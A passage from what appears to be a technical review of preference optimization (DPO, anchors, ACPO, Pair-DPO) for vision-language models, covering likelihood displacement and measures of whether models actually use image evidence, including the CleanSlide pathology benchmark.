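The DPO loss and the loss that compares two images each depend only on the difference between two implicit rewards. Neither fixes how likely the preferred answer is, and during DPO its probability often falls even while that difference grows. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They define it as a drop in the average log-probability of the preferred answers while training reduces the loss.

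Suppose training leaves the log-probability of the preferred answer, "no one is riding the motorcycle", unchanged and lowers that of the rejected answer, "a woman is riding it", by 20. With β = 0.1, the margin is 2 and the loss is 0.127. If training instead lowers the two log-probabilities by 5 and 25, the margin and the loss are the same, but the preferred answer is now $e^5\approx148$ times less likely than under the reference model.

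### Why both answers can fall together

Lowering the rejected answer's probability is often the easiest way to reduce the loss. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) considers a reference model that gives the preferred answer a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1. Even if training raises the preferred answer's probability to 1, its log-probability rises by only 0.9. For a margin of 2, the two log-probabilities must move apart by 20, so nearly all of the change has to come from the rejected answer, whose log-probability can fall without limit. A long answer about an image starts out much less likely, so its log-probability has more room to rise, but the loss can fall even if it doesn't.

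This explains why the rejected answer falls, but not why the preferred one falls with it. The cause is that both answers depend on the same parameters. If $g_w$ and $g_l$ are the gradients of the two log-probabilities, one small DPO step on a pair changes the preferred answer by

$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid m,q)\;\propto\;\|g_w\|^2-g_w\cdot g_l$$

The first term directly pushes the preferred answer's likelihood up. The second is the side effect of pushing the rejected answer down, and the preferred answer becomes less likely if this term is larger than the first. *DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) computed the overlap $g_w\cdot g_l$ for a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B model on a text dataset and found it was positive for 71.4% of the pairs. In those pairs, pushing the rejected answer down also pushes the preferred one down, though the preferred answer's likelihood may still rise overall.

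Shared tokens are one source of overlap. In "There are four planes visible" and "There are six planes visible", the words "There are" have the same context in both answers, so their contributions to the gradient cancel exactly. DPO then raises the probability of "planes visible" after "four" and lowers it after "six". These contexts are so similar that lowering the probability after "six" can also lower it after "four".

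But shared tokens can't be the whole cause, because Razin and colleagues found displacement even when each answer was a single token. They trained text models on one prompt at a time. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but variants such as "yes" became likely instead. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the answers that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

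Their explanation uses the vectors with which a model represents its output tokens. A DPO step moves the model's internal state in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. Suppose "No" is (−1, 1), "Never" is (−1.5, −1) and "Yes" is (1, 1), where the first number represents agreement. The difference is (0.5, 2), because the subtraction has removed the disagreement that "No" and "Never" share. Moving in this direction helps "Yes" by 2.5 and "No" by only 1.5. ("No" also gets a direct push from the update to its own vector, which may or may not make up for this.)

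For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score, CHES. If $H(y)$ is the sum of the model's hidden vectors over the tokens of an answer, the score is

$$\mathrm{CHES}=H(y_w)\cdot H(y_l)-\|H(y_w)\|^2$$

Like the gradient condition, this score is an overlap minus the preferred answer's squared length. In tests on subsets of 512 text pairs, higher scores were associated with larger drops in the preferred answers' log-probability. The number of edits separating the answers did not predict displacement.

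These results suggest that two remedies may conflict. Razin and colleagues recommend pairs with clearly distinct answers, while VaPR makes the answers as similar as possible to remove text-only cues. Edit distance predicted displacement poorly, so VaPR's small edits do not necessarily cause it, and computing CHES on its pairs would be a quick way to check. CHES also tends to be higher when the rejected answer is the longer one, as it usually is in POVID.

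Some theory suggests that displacement is hard to avoid. *MaPPO* (2025) summarizes an argument from later work by Rafailov and colleagues that if the preferred answers are typical samples from the reference model, their expected log-ratio is $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\|\pi_\theta)$, which cannot be positive. The preferred answers are typical samples if the reference model has already learned to reproduce them, but not if a stronger model wrote them or a judge picked them as the best of several samples.

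*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) proves that the DPO loss can also be derived from an objective whose KL-style penalty covers only the answers in the dataset. If some answer outside the dataset earns at least as high a reward as those in it, the best model for that objective gives every dataset answer at most $1/e$ (about 37%) of its probability under the reference model. DPO training may not produce such a model, but the DPO loss doesn't rule it out.

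### The anchor is a pull, not a limit

The reward anchor in mDPO adds a term that depends on the preferred answer alone:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{anchor}}=-\log\sigma\!\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid m_w,q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid m_w,q)}-\delta\Big)$$

Wang and colleagues set δ to zero. The table adds this term to the motorcycle example.

| Change in log-probability, preferred | Change in log-probability, rejected | DPO loss | Anchor loss | Sum |
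|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 (start of training) | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 1.386 |
| +5 | −15 | 0.127 | 0.474 | 0.601 |
| 0 | −20 | 0.127 | 0.693 | 0.820 |
| −5 | −25 | 0.127 | 0.974 | 1.101 |

The anchor assigns different losses to three outcomes that have the same DPO loss. The last row still has a lower total loss than the first, so a model can reduce the total loss while making the preferred answer less likely, even though Wang and colleagues describe the anchor as forcing the reward to be positive.

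The anchor's pull gets stronger relative to the DPO term as training proceeds. In the last row, the DPO term has a weight of 0.12 and the anchor a weight of 0.62, so further training would tend to raise the preferred answer's probability again. The anchor also keeps pulling after the reward passes zero. For an off-policy answer, though, a reward of zero only means it is as improbable as it was before training.

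Wang and colleagues also tried extra anchors on Bunny. Adding one that pushes the rejected answer's reward below zero changed the MMHal-Bench score from 2.96 to 2.98, but raised the share of Object HalBench descriptions with a hallucinated object from 27.0% to 29.3%. With a further anchor, which pushes down the preferred answer's reward under the cropped image, the score was 2.85 and the share was 34.7%. The extra anchors brought no clear gain, perhaps because they add to the downward pressure that can cause displacement.

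The *MDPO* paper states that DPO often lowers the likelihood of preferred answers, but it does not compare that likelihood with and without the anchor. Its evidence for the anchor is benchmark scores, which the anchor alone improved only slightly.

### Other ways to hold up the preferred answer

A common alternative is to add ordinary supervised training on the preferred answers, with a weight α. Cho and colleagues point out that this term can outweigh the DPO term. With β at 0.1 and α at 1, it pushes the preferred answer's likelihood up at least ten times as hard as DPO does, and it stays equally strong while DPO's effect fades. With a small α, the combined loss behaves much like plain DPO.

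DPO-Positive instead subtracts a penalty from the margin whenever the preferred answer's reward is below zero. In the example with changes of −5 and −25, a penalty equal to the shortfall of 0.5 raises the loss from 0.127 to 0.201. But lowering the rejected answer's log-probability by another 5 brings the loss back to 0.127, so the model can offset the penalty without making the preferred answer more likely. mDPO's anchor avoids this because it is a separate term in the loss, which lowering the rejected answer's probability does not reduce.

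Cho and colleagues' own method, Bounded-DPO, does set a floor. In the loss, it replaces the rejected answer's probability with a mixture, $\lambda\pi_\theta(y_l)+(1-\lambda)\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)$, which cannot fall below $(1-\lambda)\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)$. If the loss on a pair never rises above its starting value, the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to this mixture can't fall below its starting value either. It follows that

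$$\pi_\theta(y_w)\ge(1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)$$

With λ at 0.5, the preferred answer's probability can fall by at most a factor of 2, compared with the factor of 150 in the example. This guarantee holds only for training on a single pair, because with many pairs the average loss can fall while the loss on some of them rises.

DPO-Shift multiplies the rejected answer's reward by a factor slightly below 1, so training pushes down that answer's probability less strongly. Yang and colleagues show that this usually raises the preferred answer's probability compared with DPO, but also narrows the margin between the two answers.

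### ACPO

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ACPO*, make this factor depend on the rewards. Their loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ACPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(r(y_w)-\hat\alpha\,r(y_l)\big),\qquad \hat\alpha=\mathrm{clamp}\!\left(\frac{r(y_w)-\tau}{r(y_l)},\,0,\,1\right)$$

The target τ is 0.1 times the combined length of the two answers in tokens. The clamp keeps the coefficient between 0 and 1, and the optimizer treats the coefficient as a constant. In the experiments, Huang and colleagues used a narrower range of 0.3 to 0.95 and computed the coefficient for each batch.

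Suppose two answers have 40 tokens in total, so τ is 4, and their rewards are 2 and −3. The coefficient is then (2 − 4)/(−3), or 0.67. ACPO's loss pushes the preferred answer up with a weight of 0.018 and the rejected one down with a weight of 0.012. Under DPO, both weights would be 0.007. At these rewards, ACPO therefore pushes both answers harder than DPO does, although Huang and colleagues describe it as relaxing the pressure on the rejected one. The protection for the preferred answer could instead come from the ratio between the two pushes.

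They trained the 8B and 14B versions of InternVL3-Instruct for one epoch on about 320,000 private preference pairs, with the vision encoder frozen. For descriptions, GPT-4o wrote the preferred answers. The model wrote the rejected ones, either from the image or by continuing the start of a preferred answer with or without the image. Other pairs came from sampling at least 32 answers to a question and checking them by rule, or were based on whether answers followed formatting instructions. The description pairs probably contain cues about which model wrote each answer, so DPO and ACPO could both lower their losses on these pairs without using the image.

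The baselines were DPO, DPO-Shift, IPO (which uses a squared loss to limit overfitting), SimPO (which has no reference model) and β-DPO (which adapts β to each batch). Under DPO, the average reward of the preferred answers rose at first, then declined to about +2, while that of the rejected answers fell to −25. Under ACPO, the preferred answers' reward settled near +10 and the rejected answers' near −20. The table compares the preferred answers' reward with accuracy on POPE, using the slightly lower ACPO figure from the comparison across methods.

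| Training | Change in the preferred answers' reward | POPE, 14B | POPE, 8B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0 | 88.48 | 88.80 |
| DPO | about +2 | 86.89 | 86.85 |
| IPO | almost none | 88.71 | 85.57 |
| DPO-Shift | about half of ACPO's | 89.00 | 86.87 |
| ACPO | about +8.5 | 89.22 | 89.32 |

ACPO had the highest POPE scores at both model sizes. With ACPO, the 14B model scored 0.570 on MM-IFEval, a test of instruction following, compared with 0.480 before training and 0.500 after DPO. ACPO's gains over DPO on the main hallucination benchmarks were significant in a bootstrap test, but resampling test questions does not measure how much results vary between training runs.

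In an ablation on the 14B model, fixing the coefficient at 1 lowered the POPE score to 86.89, but this turns ACPO into standard DPO, so the ablation repeats the main comparison. A second ablation on the same model replaced the length-based target with a fixed one. This lowered POPE only to 88.51, but reduced the MMBench score from 0.830, which DPO also scored, to 0.808.

Gemini also rated ACPO's answers above those of every baseline. The ratings were based partly on how closely the answers matched the preferred answers for held-out questions. ACPO's training makes answers of that kind more likely, so the higher ratings are weak evidence of better vision.

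### Does displacement make a model abandon the image?

Huang and colleagues claim that as the preferred answers lose probability, the model stops using visual evidence and relies on its language prior. They call this "Visual Anchor Collapse". Their own reward curves fit the claim poorly. The reward for preferred answers fell from an earlier peak but was still +2 at the end of the DPO run. With β at 0.1, this means that their log-probability was 20 higher than under the reference model, making them nearly 500 million times as likely. The run therefore ended without likelihood displacement as Razin and colleagues define it.

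POPE accuracy doesn't follow the preferred answers' reward either. At 14B, IPO barely changed the reward and scored 1.8 points higher than DPO. A model can also lose accuracy on POPE by becoming too reluctant to answer "yes", as Yang and colleagues observed with OPA-DPO.

The attention analysis is more relevant to the claim. In a case study with several image panels, DPO's attention spread to earlier text while ACPO's stayed on the main subjects. Over the course of generation, ACPO gave image tokens 4.66% more attention than DPO on average, and 13.9% more at the peak. Neither figure compares DPO with the original model, so they do not show that DPO reduced attention to the image. Huang and colleagues also did not test their models with blank or swapped images.

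A fall in one answer's probability is also little evidence of which other answers became more likely. "No one is riding the motorcycle" could lose probability to the equally true "The motorcycle is parked without a rider" or to the false "A woman is riding it". A long answer also has very little probability to lose. If a 20-token sentence has a log-probability of −20, its probability is about two in a billion, so losing nearly all of it can't make a hallucination common. The changes that matter are in the next-token probabilities, which affect many other answers too.

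Experiments on text models have found a "squeezing effect", in which pushing down one token raises the scores of the others in proportion to their current probabilities. A token with probability 0.7 therefore gains seven times as much as one with probability 0.1. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) reports that during DPO, probability increasingly concentrates on the outputs that were already most likely, while the preferred answer can become less likely. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) also finds probability gains for answers that were likely before DPO but outside the preference pair.

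Whether squeezing does harm depends on which answer the model favours. In a VLM, it could strengthen a correct description or a habitual hallucination. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that answers similar in meaning to the preferred one also gained probability, which would be harmless. In a clear case of harm, Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Both answers were refusals in over 70% of the pairs, so making the rejected answer less likely often meant making a refusal less likely. Adding supervised training prevented the drop, but training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores worked better.

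The nearest evidence from VLMs comes from *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, in which Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-72B to caption COCO photographs. After standard DPO, the most likely next token often had a probability above 80%, and the model's calibration error (the mismatch between its confidence and its accuracy) rose from 0.12 to 0.25. Yet its score on CIDEr, which compares captions with human ones, went from 136.8 to 137.2. A large shift towards false descriptions would probably have lowered that score, but CIDEr is not a hallucination test, and the researchers did not check whether the image supported the favoured tokens.

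No experiment here shows that the probability lost by a VLM's preferred answer moves to answers that its language prior makes likely. A test could score several correct paraphrases and several plausible false answers for each image, before and after DPO. If the claim is right, the false answers that the model rates as most likely without the image should gain the most probability.

Anchors would not restore use of the image even if the claim were right. If training raises the log-probability of "no one" by 5 for every photograph, the anchor loss falls from 0.693 to 0.474, the same drop as if the rise depended on the photograph showing an empty seat. Chen and Li measured large text-only gains in LLaVA even though training included an anchor. ACPO's coefficient has the same limitation, because it depends only on the two rewards and the answers' lengths.

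The results on Bunny suggested that an anchor may still be useful alongside an image comparison. A model can satisfy that comparison with rewards of −0.5 under the original image and −2.5 under the second image, which makes a correct answer less likely under both. The anchor counteracts this by raising the reward under the original image.

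## After training, does the model depend more or less on the image?

A reward anchor can keep the preferred answer likely, but the model may still be getting that answer from the text alone. To find out whether training changed how much a model depends on the image, researchers have to vary the image while keeping the question fixed, both before and after training. Suppose a model answers 50% of questions correctly with the image and 30% without it before training, and 60% and 45% after training. The model has become more accurate, but the image now adds 15 percentage points to its accuracy instead of 20.

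### Blank, swapped and paired images

The simplest test removes the image or replaces it with a blank one. The drop in accuracy estimates what the image contributed, but lucky guesses can hide much of it. Ye and colleagues therefore subtract the accuracy *c* that guessing would give:

$$\rho_{\mathrm{blind}}=\frac{a_{\mathrm{blind}}-c}{a_{\mathrm{image}}-c}$$

On BLINK, a benchmark of visual perception, Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 49.3% with the images and 40.9% without them. Guessing would give 37.7%, so the model keeps only 27% of its above-chance accuracy without the images. Without the correction for guessing, the figure would be 83%. On the multiple-choice part of MathVerse, the uncorrected figure is almost the same (85%), but the corrected one is 66%.

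The result can also depend on how the image is removed. *Seeing without Looking* let models answer "unknown". Gemma-3-12B did so for 78% of heavily noised images and 9% of heavily blackened ones, but never when there was no image at all. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) adds that when there are few possible answers, a model can give the same answer by chance after the image is removed. It addresses this by degrading the image gradually and checking whether the answer stays the same at every step.

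Researchers can swap in a different image instead of a blank one, which is an unusual input. If the answer changes, the model has responded to the image, though not necessarily correctly. The test is more informative when the researchers know what the new answer should be. *Seeing without Looking* replaced the object a question asked about with a different object, so that "yes" became wrong. Six VLMs still answered "yes" in 27% to 63% of cases, and LLaVA-1.5-7B did worst.

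Paired images with opposite answers go one step further, because the model has to be right about both. Pair accuracy is the share of pairs for which it is. For the two motorcycle photographs, a model that always answers "no one" gets half the answers right but none of the pairs. (A model that picks one of the two answers at random each time would still get a quarter of the pairs.)

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VisualFLIP*, add a second measure for such pairs, the collapse rate:

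$$\mathrm{CR}=\frac{\text{pairs with a correct answer and the same answer to both images}}{\text{pairs with at least one correct answer}}$$

A model can have a low collapse rate and still fail many of the pairs. Kimi K2.6, a large open model, had a collapse rate of 2.9% but solved only 41.6% of the pairs. It nearly always changed its answer when the image changed, though often to a wrong one.

### What accuracy and attention maps miss

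Accuracy can rise while a model gets worse at using the image. Ye and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B for 400 steps on geometry problems with their real diagrams. In two runs, its benchmark accuracy rose from 17.5% to 43.6% and 45.3%. They also tested it on 600 pairs of coordinate plots, where it had to find a named point and read its position. Pair accuracy fell from 45.5% to 40.7% and 41.3%.

As noted for P²-DPO, a model can attend to an image without using it, so attention maps alone can't show how much it depends on the image. *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning consistently increased attention to image tokens across several training recipes, but describes the function of this change as unclear. Hallucination scores are also inconclusive, because a model can improve them by mentioning fewer objects.

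### Seventeen pathology models and a blank slide

Some striking failures come from medicine. *Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?* tested 17 models on 129 slides of lymph-node tissue from the CAMELYON16 collection. Each model answered a question about metastasis, the spread of cancer to the node, with a blank image, with the whole slide, and with the region that human annotators had marked as the lesion. A model that reads the tissue should do better with the slide than with the blank image, and probably better still with the lesion.

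Most of the models gave identical predictions in all three conditions. They included models for small tiles of tissue, models for whole slides, models tuned with reinforcement learning, and agent systems. With 129 slides, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of more than four points, so the test could miss a modest gain. But identical predictions are stronger evidence than similar accuracies, because sampling noise cannot produce them. The test covers only finished models, so it doesn't show which stage of training caused the problem.

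### The CleanSlide benchmark

The same researchers built CleanSlide to separate the use of image evidence from reliance on medical background knowledge or test material already seen in training. It has 148,654 four-option questions about 9,985 slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection, and covers 32 types of cancer. The training and test sets share no patients or hospitals. A language model can answer 41% of the questions without the slides. The researchers kept those questions because knowing which findings are common is a legitimate part of diagnosis.

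Image use was measured on the 13,717 test questions that three general-purpose VLMs got wrong when they voted on answers without seeing the slides. Pathologists reviewed a sample of the questions taken from earlier benchmarks. Their judgments imply that the marked answer is correct for about 86% of such questions and that about 82% require the slide.

The first of three measures is evidence-weighted accuracy (EWA):

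$$\mathrm{EWA}=a_{\mathrm{image}}\times\max\!\Big(0,\frac{a_{\mathrm{image}}-a_{\mathrm{blind}}}{1-a_{\mathrm{blind}}}\Big)$$

PairSlide, the researchers' own model, scored 67.35% with the slides and 57.76% with a blank input. The slides added 9.6 of a possible 42.2 points, or 22.7%. Multiplying that share by the 67.35% accuracy gives an EWA of 15.29%, which is the paper's headline figure for the gain from image evidence. It is therefore not the share of questions that the slide helped to answer.

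EWA also rises with accuracy that has nothing to do with the image. A model whose accuracy goes from 30% without the slide to 40% with it has an EWA of 5.7%, while one that goes from 60% to 70% has an EWA of 17.5%, although the slide adds ten points in both cases.

The other two measures use pairs of slides from different patients with the same cancer type and the same hospital. The pathology reports record a finding, such as necrosis (dead tissue), as present in slide *m* and absent in slide *m′*, so the correct answers *y* and *y′* differ. Sensitivity is the average distance between the model's answer probabilities for the two slides:

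$$\mathrm{Sens}=\mathbb{E}\big[\|p_\theta(\cdot\mid m,q)-p_\theta(\cdot\mid m',q)\|_1\big]$$

If the model gives "present" a probability of 70% for one slide and 62% for the other, and "absent" the remainder, the distance is 0.08 + 0.08 = 0.16. The maximum is 2. A model could score well here by reacting to irrelevant differences such as staining, so the third measure checks the direction of the change. With ŷ as the model's chosen answer, it is

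$$\mathrm{Dir}=\Pr\big[\hat y(m)=y\;\big|\;\hat y(m)\neq\hat y(m'),\;y\in\{\hat y(m),\hat y(m')\}\big]$$

Suppose the model answers differently for the two slides in 10 of 100 pairs, and answers "present" for the correct slide in 7 of those 10. Its directional accuracy is 70%, compared with 50% for chance, even though it gives the same answer for both slides in the other 90 pairs.

### Pair-DPO

PairSlide's training includes a loss called Pair-DPO, which compares the two real slides under each answer:

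$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{pair}}=-\tfrac12\log\sigma\big(r(m,y)-r(m',y)\big)-\tfrac12\log\sigma\big(r(m',y')-r(m,y')\big)$$

Here *r* is the implicit reward, with β equal to 1. This is the symmetric comparison of images discussed earlier, so neither a text cue nor a general preference for one slide can bring the loss below log 2. Both slides are real, which rules out traces of editing, and they come from the same hospital, which limits differences in staining and scanning. A model could still pass by using a feature that tends to accompany the finding. If necrosis is more common in aggressive tumours, the model could rely on other signs of an aggressive tumour instead.

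Pair-DPO is added to supervised training. In 26% of the steps, the model trains on a pair of slides, and its loss is the ordinary loss on the correct answers plus five times the pair loss. In the other steps, it trains on ordinary questions. The encoder that turns tiles into features stays frozen.

| Model | Accuracy with the slides | Accuracy with a blank input | EWA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 22.1% | 3.1% | 4.32% |
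| WSI-LLaVA | 46.6% | 43.4% | 2.62% |
| SlideChat | 44.7% | 41.0% | 2.81% |
| SlideChat retrained on CleanSlide | 62.7% | 56.1% | 9.40% |
| PairSlide | 67.4% | 57.8% | 15.29% |

The paper compares PairSlide's EWA of 15.29% with 2.81% for SlideChat, which it calls the best published model. SlideChat is the best only among published pathology models, since Qwen3-VL-8B has a higher EWA. That higher score is probably an artifact, because Qwen3-VL-8B was one of the three models whose wrong answers determined which questions to include. Its accuracy with blank input is therefore far below the 25% expected from guessing, and its accuracy with the slides is also below 25%.

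A fairer comparison is with the SlideChat that the researchers retrained on CleanSlide, which reached 9.40%. Retraining closed more than half of the gap between the original SlideChat and PairSlide, so the new training data mattered at least as much as all the other differences between the two models.

To isolate the loss, the researchers took one fine-tuned model and trained it for another 2,000 steps in several ways.

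| Further training | EWA | Sensitivity | Directional accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 12.70% | 0.072 | 59.1% |
| Supervised only | 12.55% | 0.084 | 60.5% |
| Supervised and mDPO's image loss | 13.94% | 0.090 | 60.7% |
| Supervised and Pair-DPO | 15.29% | 0.108 | 65.5% |
| mDPO's image loss only | 13.88% | 0.067 | 57.7% |
| Pair-DPO only | 16.69% | 0.190 | 64.8% |

Pair-DPO did better than supervised training on all three measures. The 95% intervals for EWA overlap (12.4 to 18.2 for supervised training combined with Pair-DPO, 9.7 to 14.8 for supervised training alone), but those for sensitivity do not. The effect is still small in absolute terms. With two possible answers, a sensitivity of 0.108 means that switching to the slide with the opposite finding moves about five percentage points of probability from one answer to the other. Perfect scores are unrealistic, though, because a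 report describes the whole specimen and a slide shows one section of it.

In the mDPO runs, the second image was the same slide with tiles relevant to the disease removed. Training on this comparison alone did not raise sensitivity, which is consistent with the model learning to notice missing tiles instead of reading the tissue. The experiment therefore supports comparing real slides. However, none of the runs used ordinary DPO, which compares two answers to one slide, so the experiment doesn't show whether ordinary preference training would have raised or lowered the model's dependence on the slides.

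PairSlide was the most accurate model on two outside collections, but on one of them, with 7,274 questions, its EWA was 11.16%, below the 12.48% of EAGLE, a pathology model whose preference training compares answers, not slides. A model can evidently still make substantial use of the image after ordinary preference training, although nobody reports EAGLE's score from before that training. Three models tuned with reinforcement learning had EWAs of 0.00%, 0.03% and 1.33% on CleanSlide. The researchers suggest that such training can increase reward by strengthening the model's existing expectations, but these models have no scores from before the tuning either.

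### Pair-DPO on ordinary photographs

The researchers then applied the same loss to eight general VLMs, training on 1,886 pairs from NaturalBench and testing on 1,182 pairs whose images did not appear in training. The table shows four of the models. Group accuracy is NaturalBench's strictest measure, and a model that ignores the images scores zero on it.

| Model | Group accuracy: before | Supervised | Pair-DPO | Sensitivity: before | Supervised | Pair-DPO |
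|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 8.4% | 18.4% | 21.0% | 0.430 | 0.728 | 0.908 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 14.5% | 24.1% | 28.4% | 0.710 | 0.895 | 1.062 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 25.3% | 32.4% | 33.2% | 0.983 | 1.074 | 1.222 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 30.3% | 38.9% | 39.8% | 1.129 | 1.184 | 1.277 |

Supervised training on the pairs produced most of the gain in accuracy. Across the eight models, Pair-DPO added another 0.06 to 4.28 points of accuracy and raised sensitivity to the image by a further 6% to 25%. Greater sensitivity to the image does not necessarily make a model more accurate.

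The comparison also included losses modelled on three methods from earlier sections. The one based on RE-ALIGN was generally the weakest, probably because the same answer is often true of both the original and the retrieved photograph. Those based on SymMPO and S-VCO came closer, and the S-VCO version had the best group accuracy on Qwen3-VL-8B, at 41.0%. The base model mattered more than any of these losses. Even before this training, Qwen3-VL-8B was more sensitive to the image than LLaVA-1.5-7B was after Pair-DPO.

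### Does DPO improve the vision encoder?

There is also evidence that ordinary preference training strengthens vision. Song, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT*, built VLMs from Qwen2.5 language models and SigLIP2 vision encoders of several sizes. They then trained each VLM further on the same 20,000 preference pairs, using either DPO or supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers, and updated the vision encoder along with the rest of the model.

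DPO did better than supervised fine-tuning, and its advantage was largest on tasks that depend most on vision. With one encoder, it scored 4.2 points higher on reading text and charts and 2.4 points higher on vision-centred tests such as MMVP. On questions that rely on scientific or mathematical knowledge, the difference was only around 0.3 points. DPO on 3,000 pairs averaged 60.4, compared with 59.5 for supervised fine-tuning on 40,000.

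Song and colleagues tested whether the encoder itself had changed by detaching it and training a simple classifier on its features. On ImageNet, a standard test of image classification, encoders from the DPO models were up to 1.96 points more accurate than those from the supervised models. The DPO encoders were also better at identifying what each patch of an image shows. The researchers then froze the trained encoders and attached them to a new language model. The average score was 52.4 with the original SigLIP2 encoder, 54.6 with one that had gone through instruction tuning and supervised fine-tuning, and 55.6 when DPO replaced the supervised fine-tuning.

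These results count against the idea that DPO teaches a model only wording. The gains on charts are weaker evidence, because Ye and colleagues found that training on gray canvases can also improve answers about real diagrams. But the encoder also became better at classifying photographs, which training on gray canvases is unlikely to achieve. This suggests that the content of the training images mattered. A DPO run on the same pairs with blank images would test this.

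The comparison has two limits. DPO used both answers in each pair, while supervised fine-tuning used only the preferred one, an imbalance that Song and colleagues acknowledge. DPO's advantage also doesn't show that it improved the encoder from its starting point, since supervised fine-tuning might have damaged it. However, the DPO encoders got better at ImageNet as the number of pairs grew and the supervised ones did not, which suggests that damage isn't the whole explanation.

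### Why a better encoder may not be enough

The encoder supplies features, and the language model determines how much weight they get. Suppose a model's log-odds for "no one" over "a woman" are the sum of a text preference and the visual evidence. Before training, the text preference is 0 and the evidence is +2 for the empty motorcycle and −2 for the one with a rider, so the model answers both correctly. Training then improves the encoder, which strengthens the evidence to +3 and −3, but also raises the text preference to 4. The totals are now 7 and 1, so the model answers "no one" both times, even though the visual evidence distinguishes the two images more strongly than before.

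This is why Song and colleagues' results need to be tested with changed images, which their main experiments do not include. Veikherman and colleagues found that image tokens contain evidence the model does not use, which is another reason to run such a test.

A model can learn to use the image better without a better encoder. Ye and colleagues froze the encoder when they trained a 7B model on questions about plots that it could not answer without the image. Its pair accuracy at finding named points rose from 76.8% to 94.8%, and its accuracy on the kinds of questions it had trained for fell to zero when gray canvases replaced the test images. The encoder was trainable in the long training run where the model got worse at finding named points, but the two experiments also differ in data, length and model size, so they don't show that training the encoder caused the decline.

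In *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in four environments where a VLM acts as an agent. Reinforcement learning barely changed how much information a classifier could extract from the vision encoder, but increased how much it could extract from the language model's layers. Those layers also attended more to image tokens. Adding a fixed bias towards these tokens in the model from before reinforcement learning recovered part of the gain on questions about the environment, so attention was part of the cause of that gain.

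### Satellite images before and after DPO

Liu, Yao and colleagues (2026) directly compared a model before and after DPO in *Lightweight Adaptation of General-Purpose VLMs for Multispectral and SAR Image Understanding*. They adapted Qwen3-VL-8B to satellite data, giving it five optical views and one radar view of each location. The model had to list the land cover types and state the evidence for them. They trained it first with supervised fine-tuning, then with DPO on 2,000 pairs.

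Two annotators rated 120 answers about 30 locations without knowing whether the model had received the images. The rate of physically plausible evidence was 0.893 with images and 0.321 without them. Both rates were the same after supervised fine-tuning and after the DPO that followed.

Each rejected answer in the preference pairs omits one correct land cover type from its list but still cites the evidence for it. A model can detect this contradiction without the image, so the pairs contain a strong text-only cue. Even so, training on them did not measurably reduce the model's dependence on the images.

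But the DPO stage changed the model very little, raising the main accuracy score (micro F1) only from 0.824 to 0.828, so the ratings would probably stay the same. Thirty locations are also too few to detect a small shift. Liu and colleagues ran a more precise test, but only on the fine-tuned model. Its score fell from 0.818 to 0.574 without images and to 0.481 with all six views taken from a different location. Wrong images lowered the score more than missing ones, as expected if the answers depend on the images. Repeating this test after DPO would be a better check than the ratings.

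### Reinforcement learning on the same base model

*VisualFLIP* allows a comparison of models before and after reinforcement learning. It has 687 pairs of images, and the images in each pair differ in one detail that reverses the answer, such as a count or the angle of a mirror. Zhu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B and five models that other groups had trained from it with reinforcement learning, all of which can use tools such as zoom.

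| Model | Pair accuracy | Collapse rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 9.2% | 53.0% |
| DeepEyes | 7.1% | 53.0% |
| PixelReasoner | 7.9% | 51.6% |
| CoF | 10.6% | 47.4% |
| Mini-o3 | 7.3% | 44.7% |
| DeepEyesV2 | 9.2% | 42.6% |

Four of the five models repeated their answers less often than the original, but none solved many more pairs. DeepEyesV2 changed its answer more often but was not correct more often. Pair accuracy is so low that some of the single correct answers must be guesses, which makes the collapse rate hard to interpret for these models.

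Much stronger models do far better. GPT-5.5 solved 78.6% of the pairs with a collapse rate of 5.8%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash solved 81.2% with a collapse rate of 7.3%, so VLMs do not inevitably fail to update their answers. The failure can return in conversation, however, where a model's own earlier answer becomes a textual cue. When the second image followed the first in the same chat, the pair accuracy of Qwen3.6-Plus fell from 80.2% to 49.3%, and that of Gemini 3.5 Flash fell to 69.1%.

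### Rewarding sensitivity to a masked image

Some researchers build dependence on the image into the training objective. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, first examined 200 errors of a model trained with GRPO and attributed 67% of them to misreading the image. Their method, PAPO, adds a reward for giving different output probabilities when most of the image is hidden:

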